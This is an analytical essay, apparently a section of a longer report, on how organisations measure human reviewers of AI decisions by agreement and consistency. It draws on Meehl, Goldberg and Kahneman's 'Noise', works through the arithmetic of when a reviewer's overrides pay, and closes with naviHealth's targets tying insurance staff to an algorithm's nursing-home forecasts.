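# Measuring Human Reviewers Against AI Consistency, and Removing Them From Oversight

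## What human reviewers are for and how their disagreement is measured

A human reviewer checks what an AI system produces and changes or stops it when it is wrong. Insurers, hospitals, social media companies and software firms all use human reviewers. When a decision takes effect only after a person has approved it, the arrangement is called a human in the loop. Organisations commonly assess their reviewers by measuring agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. Agreement between people is often fairly low, while AI systems are fairly consistent when they judge the same case again. Some have concluded from this that the AI is the better reviewer and that human reviewers can be removed.

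*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a comment on Reddit, a site where volunteer moderators run the discussion groups. A bot removed the comment because it matched a word filter, one moderator restored it, and another removed it again. Suppose a third moderator would have left it up. The moderators would then be split two to one, while the filter would remove the comment every time. A language model applying the group's written rules would probably be almost as consistent.

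Disputes like this are common. Five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities contain about 4.3 million actions, and 13.5% of them belonged to cases in which moderators (including bots) acted in opposite ways. This figure may be higher than the rate across Reddit as a whole, because these communities chose to publish their logs and many of them are political.

### The jobs of a reviewer

In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons why a regulator might want a person involved in an automated decision. Some are modest, such as slowing a process down or preserving a job. The four that matter most for what follows are catching errors, handling cases that nobody foresaw, bearing responsibility, and giving the affected person a hearing.

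The most obvious purpose of human reviewers is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and start docking their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found 93% of the accusations wrong. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44% were wrong, which is still a terrible rate. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so human review may not explain the whole gap. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

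Human reviewers can catch cases that a system's designers did not foresee. Crootof and colleagues imagine a tool that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient will recognize this, but the tool may well not detect the problem. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against assuming that an automated system will hand over control in situations it was not designed for, because many systems have no mechanism for detecting them.

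People are held responsible partly because no one else can be. The law treats an AI tool as property, as Tate and Yang point out in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, so the tool cannot be held responsible for what it does. Crootof and colleagues add that a reviewer can fairly be blamed only if they have the power, information, judgment and time to decide otherwise. A reviewer without these is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result they could not have changed.

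Finally, a hearing lets the person affected by a decision learn the reasons for it, contest it and tell their side. That may matter to them even when the decision stands.

An agreement score measures only part of what human reviewers are for. It compares two judges' answers to the same set of cases, with both choosing from the same short list. It can show whether a reviewer catches errors if the reviewer's answers are compared with the ground truth, meaning the answers that the evaluator takes as correct. If they are compared with the AI's answers instead, every AI error that the reviewer corrects counts as a disagreement and lowers the score. Unforeseen cases are rare almost by definition, so a reviewer who gets the one bizarre case in a thousand right gains only a tenth of a percentage point. The score does not measure responsibility at all. Giving the affected person a hearing may even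 lower it, because the reviewer then knows something that the other judge does not and may rightly answer differently.

### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. It makes judges look more reliable than they are when one answer dominates. Two moderators who leave up nearly every post will agree on most of them, whether or not they read them.

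Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the matches that chance alone would produce. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge made decisions at their usual rate (removing one post in ten, say) but picked the posts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

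Krippendorff's alpha starts from the other end, with disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is more flexible than kappa. *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains that alpha works with any number of judges, with missing data, and with graded scales, where small disagreements can count for less than large ones. Cohen's kappa needs the same two judges on every case, so most moderation teams can't use it, because whoever is on shift takes the next post.

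The table shows two invented batches of 100 posts, each labelled by reviewers A and B.

| | Mostly harmless posts | Evenly divided posts |
|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 4 | 44 |
| Only A removes | 6 | 6 |
| Only B removes | 6 | 6 |
| Both leave up | 84 | 44 |
| Percentage agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.76 |

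In the mostly harmless batch, each reviewer removes 10 posts in 100. By chance, they would both remove a post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both leave it up 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time. They actually agree 88% of the time, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. In the evenly divided batch, they would agree by chance only 50% of the time, so twelve disagreements there give a kappa of 0.76.

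Raw agreement and kappa each show only part of how well the reviewers agree. The low kappa reflects real disagreement, because the reviewers jointly remove only 4 of the 16 posts that either of them would remove. But when nearly every answer is the same, kappa and alpha can fall or become unstable even though the judges often match, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside them. A headline that human reviewers reach "only 0.33" therefore means little unless the reader knows how many posts they removed. Raw agreement alone is no better, yet it is often the only figure available. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) reviewed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 had no chance-corrected statistic.

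No agreement coefficient can show that judges are right, because consistent judges can make the same mistakes. As Caban puts it, "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." One of the Reddit bots removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter for a ban on transgender topics. Two copies of that filter would agree on every post, including the ones they both got wrong.

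### Overrides and automation bias

An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject what the AI proposed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was incorrect, however experienced they were.

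Timidity and workload can also keep reviewers from challenging a system. The EDPS notes that operators may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right, or may feel unqualified to challenge it. Tate and Yang heard from organisations where a colleague with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour. An expert then spends hours checking it, or sometimes just lets it through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must click through one request after another stop attending to what they approve.

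An agreement score rewards reviewers for deferring to the AI, even when it is wrong. If an AI gets 5 posts in 100 wrong, a reviewer who approves every decision scores 100%, and a reviewer who overrides only those five scores 95%.

### Three sources of variance

Judgment variance is the spread of answers that people give to the same case, whatever its cause. Different causes imply quite different things about the people.

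Some of the spread comes from slips and fatigue, which lead the same person to answer differently on different days. Crootof and colleagues mention a study in which juvenile court judges handed down longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team had unexpectedly lost. This kind of variation is noise, the part of judgment variance that is unwanted error, rather than a difference of perspective.

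Reviewers also differ in stable ways, such as one being consistently stricter or more knowledgeable than another. When the question is factual, a stable difference can mean that one person is reliably right and the other reliably wrong. Alipour and colleagues examined 11,587 pairs of contradictory actions by human moderators and found that the moderator who reversed the earlier action had, on average, 51 days more experience. They interpret this as experts correcting novices. That may be right, but 51 days is not much, and seniority may give moderators more confidence to overrule a colleague as well as more skill.

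Some cases have no single right answer. A phrase can be ordinary in one group and offensive in another, which is why *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) treats hate speech as a domain without one objective ground truth and warns that majority labels hide this variation. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which better instructions or more care can remove, from signal, which comes from the beliefs and experience that people must draw on to answer at all. AI models can also disagree about a post under the rules of the social network Bluesky, and when they do, they tend to cite different parts of the policy, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026).

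Can anyone tell these sources apart in real data? Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model a person's answer as the sum of four terms:

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

For case *j*, μⱼ is the true answer and βⱼ is the difficulty. For person *i*, ρᵢ is their standing tendency and σᵢⱼₜ is their momentary error. In cases without a single right answer, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ replaces μⱼ, so the true answer differs from person to person.

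Chew and colleagues applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, then reviewed the answers two months later. When the consensus was the ground truth, errors varied mostly between items (a standard deviation of 0.74, against 0.30 between people and 0.22 between rounds). When each person's own later verdict was the ground truth, the variation between items fell to 0.05 and the variation between people rose to 1.19. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error against the consensus, but people were less likely to reject their own answers to these items later. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, since the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of answers, and the data come from only four people on one task. Still, both analyses used the same answers and differed only in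 which answers counted as correct.

The same data set also gives a rough idea of how much disagreement is error. *VariErr NLI* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once annotators had withdrawn labels they no longer stood by, so a fair amount of the disagreement was error in the annotators' own judgment. Removing labels that colleagues rejected raised alpha to 0.69, but this is weaker evidence because removing such labels is almost certain to raise agreement. Even then, the items kept an average of 1.28 labels each.

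### The argument for removing the reviewer

The reasoning that leads from disagreement to removal runs as follows.

1. People who judge the same case give different answers.
2. The evaluator scores that variance as error. *An assumption enters here: that each case has one right answer, so that any spread around it is a fault.*
3. The machine, given the same case again, varies less.
4. The machine therefore scores higher.
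5. The organisation removes the person.

The assumption at step 2 is an old one. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) says that a single ground truth label "has long dominated ML practice". Even people who study disagreement find it hard to avoid. Alipour and colleagues needed a correct answer for each disputed comment to test language models, so they used the last action in the log, because that was the decision that stood. By that rule, the moderator who restored the comment in the case at the start of this section was wrong, but would have been right if the log had ended one action earlier.

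The assumption that each case has one correct answer is reasonable in some work. *CoPE* (2025) explains that large platforms mostly give frontline moderators no discretion, and write black-and-white policies so that different reviewers will reach the same result. A moderator who departs from such a policy has made a mistake by the platform's standard, even if the policy is a bad one. For less obvious settings, Chew and colleagues suggest that assuming a single truth is defensible when disagreement is concentrated in particular hard cases, and much less so when it follows particular people.

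Step 3 is an empirical claim that holds only within limits. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times over, under twelve versions of the task. When nothing changed between runs, the median Fleiss' kappa (the version for three or more sets of answers) was 0.91. When the researchers changed the set-up, for instance by showing six tweets at a time or asking for a confidence score, the median fell to 0.76. Agreement with the human majority was 0.54. Depending on the model and the set-up, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. People are sensitive to such changes too, but apparently less so. The models' estimates moved 1.4 times as much as human ones for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech, though the human and machine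 versions of the task were not identical. The models included GPT-5.4 but no Claude or Gemini model, and other or later models may be steadier. An organisation that fixes one model and one prompt gets the consistency it was promised, but its choice of prompt also decides a great many borderline cases, and rerunning that prompt will never reveal them.

Step 5 needs the further premise that the score covered what the reviewer was there to do. It may have, if the job was to apply a fixed code to routine posts. But if the job included answering for the decision or hearing the person whose post was removed, the machine's higher score is irrelevant to who should do that part.

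## The case for consistency, and the arithmetic of overrides

Social scientists began comparing human judgment with mechanical rules in the 1920s. The rules usually did as well as the experts or better. This research is the best evidence that replacing an inconsistent person with a consistent procedure can improve decisions, and it also suggests how to tell when a person should override the procedure.

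### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula predicts better when both have the same facts about a person. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

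Some of the formulas were crude. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about Illinois prisoners, such as their age and whether they had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. The count produced a prediction for every prisoner, whereas the prison psychiatrists who judged them left many cases undecided.

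Experts were no more accurate than a formula even when they had more information. In a 1943 study, counselors predicted students' college grades from test scores, questionnaires and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude test and high school grades did about as well as the counselors for women and better for men.

Grove and Meehl also report on a later collection of 136 studies of medical and behavioural predictions. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. A clear win meant a gap of about 60% correct against 50%. The expert had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less, so if anything the comparison favoured the experts. The experts' experience and training made little difference.

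Clinicians often object that they treat individuals, while statistics describe groups. Grove and Meehl reply that a patient considering an operation would want to know how often it works, and would be right to distrust a surgeon who refused to answer on the grounds that every patient is unique.

Recht thinks the formula wins almost by definition because of how the contest is scored. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for all 100 is right 70 times. An expert who has only the records might predict success for 70 and failure for 30, but cannot tell which prisoners are which, and so will be right about 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

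In general, the best prediction for people with data *x* is the value of *p* that minimises

qₓ S(p, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(p, 0)

Here qₓ is the share of people with that data for whom the outcome occurs, and S(p, y) is the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y* (1 if it occurs, 0 if not). Nothing else about the person enters the formula. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of metric determines which procedure is best.

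The argument holds only if there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and the future resembles the past. The last condition often fails. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades, although within years they no longer work well.

### The clinician against a model of the clinician

A formula fitted to past outcomes has an advantage because its designer had the right answers. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested formulas that lacked this advantage. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's scores on the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from 11 of those scores. The equations therefore imitated the psychologists and contained no information about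 the patients' actual diagnoses.

Goldberg then compared both sets of ratings with the diagnoses. The correlation was 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model. In 25 of the 29 pairs, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. Even when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

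The explanation comes from the lens model equation, which psychologists use to separate a judge's knowledge from the judge's consistency:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | Meaning | Typical psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Accuracy: the correlation between the judgments and the truth | 0.28 |
| Rₑ | How well the best linear formula predicts the truth from the available facts | 0.46 |
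| Rₛ | How well a linear formula predicts the judge's own answers | 0.77 |
| G | How closely the judge's linear formula matches the best one | 0.68 |
| C | How far the judge is right about whatever the linear formulas miss | 0.08 |

A linear model of the judge follows its own formula perfectly, so its Rₛ is 1 and the second half of the equation vanishes. Its accuracy is G × Rₑ, or 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist follows the same formula less faithfully, and multiplying by 0.77 brings 0.31 down to 0.24. The second half of the equation then gives back about 0.05. (The total differs slightly from 0.28 because the table's figures are rounded averages.)

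The psychologists noticed something that linear models of their judgment missed, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency. Some of that apparent inconsistency may have been a consistent policy too complicated for a linear model to capture. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of the same data, found that certain nonlinear models described the psychologists' ratings better than linear ones.

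In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) argued that even linear models with random weights beat human judges, as long as each fact counts in the right direction. This suggests that experts are better at knowing which facts matter than at combining them.

Language models often label text more consistently than people do, according to earlier research cited in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025). But this may not give them the advantage that Goldberg's models had. Those models took their policies from the psychologists, so they started with the same G. An AI model has its own policy, so its G can differ. With Goldberg's Rₑ of 0.46, a perfectly consistent linear model with a G of 0.5 would reach an accuracy of only 0.23, which is lower than the typical psychologist's.

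### Bias, noise and the insurance audit

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein brought the case for consistency to a wide audience in their book *Noise* (2021). Its central equation applies to judgments that have a correct numerical answer:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average, measured as a standard deviation. Suppose the right premium for an insurance policy is $1,000. A firm's underwriters quote $1,100 on average, with a standard deviation of $300. Their mean squared error is 100² + 300², or 100,000. A program that always quotes $1,250 has a mean squared error of 250², or 62,500. The program is better by this measure, even though its average quote is further from the right price. If it always quoted $1,350, its mean squared error would be 122,500, which is worse than the underwriters'.

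Noise has several components. One underwriter may charge more than colleagues for everything, which is level noise. Another may be unusually strict with restaurants and lenient with shops, which is stable pattern noise. The same underwriter may also quote differently on a different day, which is occasion noise. Advisor Perspectives' *Understanding Our Dismal Ability to Forecast* (2021) puts the components into one equation:

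mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The book's best-known evidence comes from an insurance company. In a 2015 exercise called a noise audit, Kahneman gave 48 underwriters there a series of cases, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*. He compared each pair of underwriters by dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two, as he explains in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). Executives expected a figure of about 10%. The median was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports. At 55%, one customer might get a quote of $725 and another $1,275 for the same risk.

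This is a serious problem even if the average premium is exactly right, because a customer's price depends on who happens to pick up the file. The stakes are higher in criminal courts. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary by two of the book's authors, describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that a noise audit does not require anyone to know the correct answer. If two underwriters give the same case very different prices, at least one of them is wrong. This makes audits cheap and hard to dispute, but a program that always gives the same quote would pass even if the quote were bad.

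For simple judgments, Kahneman suggests asking whether a rule or an algorithm could replace the person. For complex ones he prefers "decision hygiene", which includes breaking a problem into parts and judging each part independently before forming an overall view. In a 2021 review for Econlib, Arnold Kling argues that reducing noise amounts to asking people to behave more like machines, and that computers are better at that.

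### What consistency does not fix

Removing noise does not remove bias that judges share. Stock analysts disagree about a company's future earnings, but their average forecast is usually too optimistic, as Advisor Perspectives points out. If they all adopted the average, they would agree but still usually be too optimistic. Models of experts have the same problem. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model built from their judgments will also give that information the wrong weight.

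Sibony accepts that algorithms can pick up bias from the human judgments used to train them. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, he says the right response is to make sure algorithms are not biased instead of rejecting them all. That is reasonable where someone can check the algorithm against the truth, but a noise audit cannot provide that check.

Even measuring the average error may not be enough. Suppose a program quotes every restaurant $300 too much and every shop $300 too little, with no variation between repeated runs. If the firm insures equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, even though every quote is wrong by $300. The error equation handles this correctly if the firm calculates the bias separately for each kind of case, but a firm that looks only at the overall average will miss the errors.

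Identical judges also make identical mistakes, so averaging their judgments does not reduce the error. Take the underwriters who quote $1,100 on average with a standard deviation of $300. If four of them price a policy independently and the firm averages their quotes, their noise² falls from 90,000 to 22,500. Their bias² is still 10,000, so their mean squared error is 32,500, about half that of the program, which quotes $1,250 no matter how many times it is run.

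Goldberg found the same advantage in real data. The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the truth, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model. Having 29 people judge every case is very expensive, as Goldberg recognized. But an organisation that compares its AI with one reviewer at a time may miss that two or three reviewers together might do better than either.

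### Criticisms of *Noise*, and the replies

*Signal failure* (Prospect, 2021) objects that the error equation needs a true value, which many of the book's examples lack. The book concedes that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments. Criminal sentencing appears to be that kind of judgment, so it is unclear what true value the judges' sentences should be measured against.

Kahneman and Sibony define noise as *unwanted* variability. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film critics to agree, but that an organisation that makes decisions often wants them to be consistent. Sibony gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, at least one of whom must be wrong.

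This reply works well for diagnoses and insurance prices. For sentencing, fairness is the better argument, because two people who did the same thing should not get very different punishments just because they had different judges. The Prospect critic agrees that this would be unfair. But fairness between defendants is only a reason to give them the same sentence. It does not show that the average sentence is right, or that a machine that imposes it is more accurate than the judges.

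The critic's other main complaint is that the equation treats errors in both directions as equally bad. If an engineer underestimates the load an elevator can carry, the company wastes some money, but if the engineer overestimates it, people may die. The book acknowledges this too. When errors in one direction do more harm, bringing everyone to the same estimate can be worse than leaving the estimates spread out, because the shared estimate may be wrong in the dangerous direction. Defining noise as unwanted variability does not resolve this objection. An organisation has to include the difference in harm in its measure of error, and mean squared error leaves it out.

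In *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (2021), Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth object to the term "stable pattern noise". Researchers in their tradition, which produced the lens model, call the same thing a judgment policy, and it reflects a person's goals, values, training and experience. They argue that differences in policy are often honest differences of opinion and deserve examination.

Their version of the lens model equation helps to separate inconsistency from differences in policy. The correlation between two people's judgments is roughly G × Rₛ₁ × Rₛ₂, where G now measures how similar their policies are and each Rₛ measures how consistently one of them applies their policy. Two people with identical policies, each with an Rₛ of 0.77 like Goldberg's typical psychologist, would have a correlation of only about 0.59, which better consistency would fix. If G is low, the two people want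 or believe different things, and much of their disagreement will remain even if each becomes more consistent.

Doherty and colleagues describe a case where this distinction mattered. Inspectors at the US agency that regulates trucking companies were imposing different fines for identical violations. Facilitators had the inspectors judge the same cases independently, much as in a noise audit, then calculated how much weight each gave to factors such as culpability and past conduct, and showed them where their weights differed. After several rounds of discussion and field testing, the inspectors agreed on a common formula, which the agency put on their laptops. Averaging the fines would also have produced consistency, but without anyone deciding how much a company's past conduct should matter.

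Kahneman would probably have few objections to that process. He told Nesterak that the book's aim is to reduce noise while keeping human judgment. He also called the book "premature in a way" because he and his coauthors had worked on the idea for only six or seven years.

### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl knew that an expert sometimes has relevant information that a formula leaves out. In his example, a statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. If the professor has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows about it should ignore the table.

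But people often think they have found a broken-leg exception when they haven't. Meehl's solution was to check how often a clinician who insists that a case is different has been right when making that claim. If the clinician's record is worse than the actuarial table's, Meehl would ignore the claim: "always the actuary will have the final word."

Grove and Meehl point out that professionals who say they use both their judgment and the formula must still choose between them when the two conflict. A dean, for example, cannot both admit and reject the same applicant. A human reviewer faces the same choice whenever they disagree with an AI.

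The studies of experts and formulas do not settle how often a reviewer's judgment should prevail when the reviewer and the AI disagree. Most of them compare experts and formulas that each judge every case. Grove and Meehl excluded some comparisons because the clinicians could decline to make a prediction, which would have let them skip the hardest cases. That was fair for their purpose, but a reviewer can nearly always accept the AI's answer and intervene only when something looks wrong. Such a reviewer might do worse than the AI if each judged every case alone, yet still improve the final decisions.

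### When an override pays

Meehl's proposal to keep score also needs to weight mistakes, because some do more harm than others. In an invented example, an AI decides 10,000 cases. A reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors (the catch rate) and wrongly overrides 4% of its correct decisions. Each missed error counts as 10 units of harm and each wrong override as 1. The table shows what happens as the AI improves and the reviewer stays the same.

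| AI error rate | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 180 | 60 | 30 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 120 | 40 | 20 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | 388 | 396 | 398 |
| Override precision | 32% | 13% | 7% |
| Total errors after review | 508 | 436 | 418 |
| Cost without the reviewer | 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost with the reviewer | 1,588 | 796 | 598 |

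At a 3% error rate, the reviewer makes 568 overrides and is right in 180 of them, an override precision of 32%. The reviewer raises the total number of errors from 300 to 508 but cuts the total cost almost in half, because the 180 errors they catch would have cost far more than the 388 they introduce. By Meehl's test, the organisation should still ignore this reviewer, because the AI is right in most of the cases where they disagree. The reduction in cost is consistent with the decision theory behind Meehl's result, since Recht's cost function S can assign a higher cost to some mistakes than to others, while a simple count of hits treats them all alike.

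A reviewer whose skill stays the same looks worse as the AI improves. The reviewer in the table is equally skilled in all three columns, but precision falls from 32% to 7% because there are fewer errors to find and slightly more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. A manager who tracked only precision might conclude that the reviewer was becoming careless. When the AI's error rate is 1%, that manager might remove a reviewer whose overrides are wrong 87% of the time but who still saves 204 units.

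There is also a real point at which removal pays. If *p* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the rate of wrong overrides, the reviewer reduces the total cost when

p × c × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − p) × f × (cost of a wrong override)

With the numbers above, the two sides are equal when *p* is about 0.66%. Below that, the reviewer does more harm than good. At a 0.5% error rate, for example, the reviewer raises the cost from 500 to 598. The organisation would be right to remove this reviewer from these cases, if catching errors were the reviewer's only job.

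The break-even point can also be written as a precision, the share of overrides that are correct. When a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, one correct override offsets ten wrong ones, so the reviewer needs a precision of only 1 in 11, or about 9%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the required precision is 50%, and this reviewer would be worth having only if the AI's error rate were above 6.25%.

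The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **The cost of a missed error.** If it is 100 units instead of 10, the break-even error rate falls from 0.66% to about 0.07%.
- **The rate of wrong overrides.** If better training or better information brings it down from 4% to 1%, the break-even rate falls to about 0.17%.
- **The cost of the review itself.** The table treats the reviewer's time as free. If each review costs 0.05 units, the break-even rate rises to about 1.5%.

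The catch rate may also fall as the AI improves, because reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking carefully and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If the catch rate at a 1% error rate were 40% instead of 60%, the cost with the reviewer would be 996, almost the same as without one. An organisation cannot calculate the catch rate from its override records, because they do not include the errors that everyone missed. It has to measure the rate another way, for instance by planting errors itself.

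An organisation can also have the reviewer check some cases instead of all or none. Suppose the AI's error rate is 0.5%, so 10,000 cases contain 50 errors, and the organisation can identify 500 cases that contain 25 of them. If the reviewer sees only those 500 and performs as before, they catch 15 of the 25 errors and wrongly override 19 correct decisions. The total cost is then 369, compared with 500 with no review and 598 with review of every case.

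## Insurance staff held to an algorithm's forecast

An employer has to find out how many of a reviewer's overrides were right to know whether they help. naviHealth, a company that manages care for American health insurers, instead gave its staff a target based on how closely patients' nursing home stays matched a computer forecast. An extra day counted against the employee whether or not the patient needed it.

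naviHealth's clients sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT revealed the targets in 2023, in a series that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. They relied on internal documents and on former employees, most of them anonymous.

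### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

Many older patients go from hospital to a nursing home for skilled nursing or therapy, which insurers call post-acute care. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of this care after a three-day hospital stay. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need.

A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation. The case manager also answers questions about whether the patient can do things such as eat with a spoon or understand a newspaper. The software looks for similar patients in a database of about six million and returns an estimated length of stay. It estimated 17 days for one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes.

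The database records how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that length of stay also depends on family support and on what patients can afford. In such data, a patient who left on day 15 because the money ran out looks the same as one who recovered in 15 days. Many patients would also need more time than the average, even if the tool calculated that average perfectly. naviHealth has published no studies of the tool's accuracy and would not give details of the database.

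Several former employees said the forecast helped them understand what a patient was likely to need. Nursing homes had also long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, so there was waste to cut, and most people would rather recover at home.

### The 3% and 1% targets

In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the forecast. In 2023 it cut the figure to less than 1%. The company calculated the difference over a case manager's whole caseload, so if the forecasts for ten patients added up to 100 days, the ten could stay a total of 101 days. A case manager who got one patient ten more days had to cut nine days from other patients' stays.

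Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told Ross and Herman that her supervisors gave her a 3% target and later a 1% target, and that the company fired her in 2023. The reasons included both the length-of-stay target and missed paperwork deadlines. naviHealth said that the 1% figure came from company-wide data and was one of several measures. It said supervisors would look into why someone missed the target and would not judge anyone on that number alone.

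The 2023 target included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital. So if a patient with a 17-day forecast deteriorated and returned to hospital on day 3, the case manager gained 14 days to use on other patients. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, including them in 2023 offset part of the tightening from 3% to 1%.

### Why the target makes good judgment a fault

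Suppose the forecast is 17 days but the patient needs 25. A case manager who correctly gets the stay extended to day 25 adds eight days to the deviation, while one who wrongly lets coverage end on day 17 adds none. Neither score would change if the patient needed only 17 days. Like an agreement score, the measure rewards deference even when the forecast is wrong.

The best defence of the target is that it applies to a whole caseload rather than to each patient. If the forecasts are right on average, some patients will leave earlier than forecast and others later, and the differences should roughly cancel out for a case manager with good judgment.

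That works only with a very large number of patients. Suppose every forecast is 20 days, and patients need 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 8 days. A case manager has 50 patients a month and gives each one exactly the care they need. The average stay for a group that size has a standard deviation of 8/√50, or 1.13 days, but the target allows only 0.2 days above the forecast. The case manager would miss the target by chance in about 43% of months. Over a year with 600 patients, the chance of missing it would be about 27%.

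A small error in the forecasts makes missing the annual target much more likely. If patients need 21 days on average instead of the predicted 20, the same case manager would miss it more than 99% of the time. Their performance record would then show a failure caused by the software.

Chance matters far less across the whole company, so a 1% deviation there would be worth investigating, but it would be as much a reason to check the forecasts as the staff. If the staff meet the target, recorded stays will match the forecasts almost perfectly, which makes the software look accurate even if patients are leaving too soon.

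UnitedHealth may have wanted consistency, which is a reasonable aim. Ross and Herman report that Optum, the UnitedHealth division that took over naviHealth, tried to standardise how its growing staff handled cases. But unlike a noise audit, the target did not measure whether case managers agreed with one another.

According to one training document, when a nursing home argued that a patient was not safe to leave, case managers were to explain that the forecast already accounted for severity and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The question is fair, but unlike Meehl's test for broken-leg exceptions, the deviation target did not account for how often the exceptions proved right.

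Some patients clearly still qualified for care when the algorithm predicted they would go home. In 2021, employees complained about two who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. The case managers had recommended longer stays, but the company's physicians had overruled them.

### UnitedHealth's account

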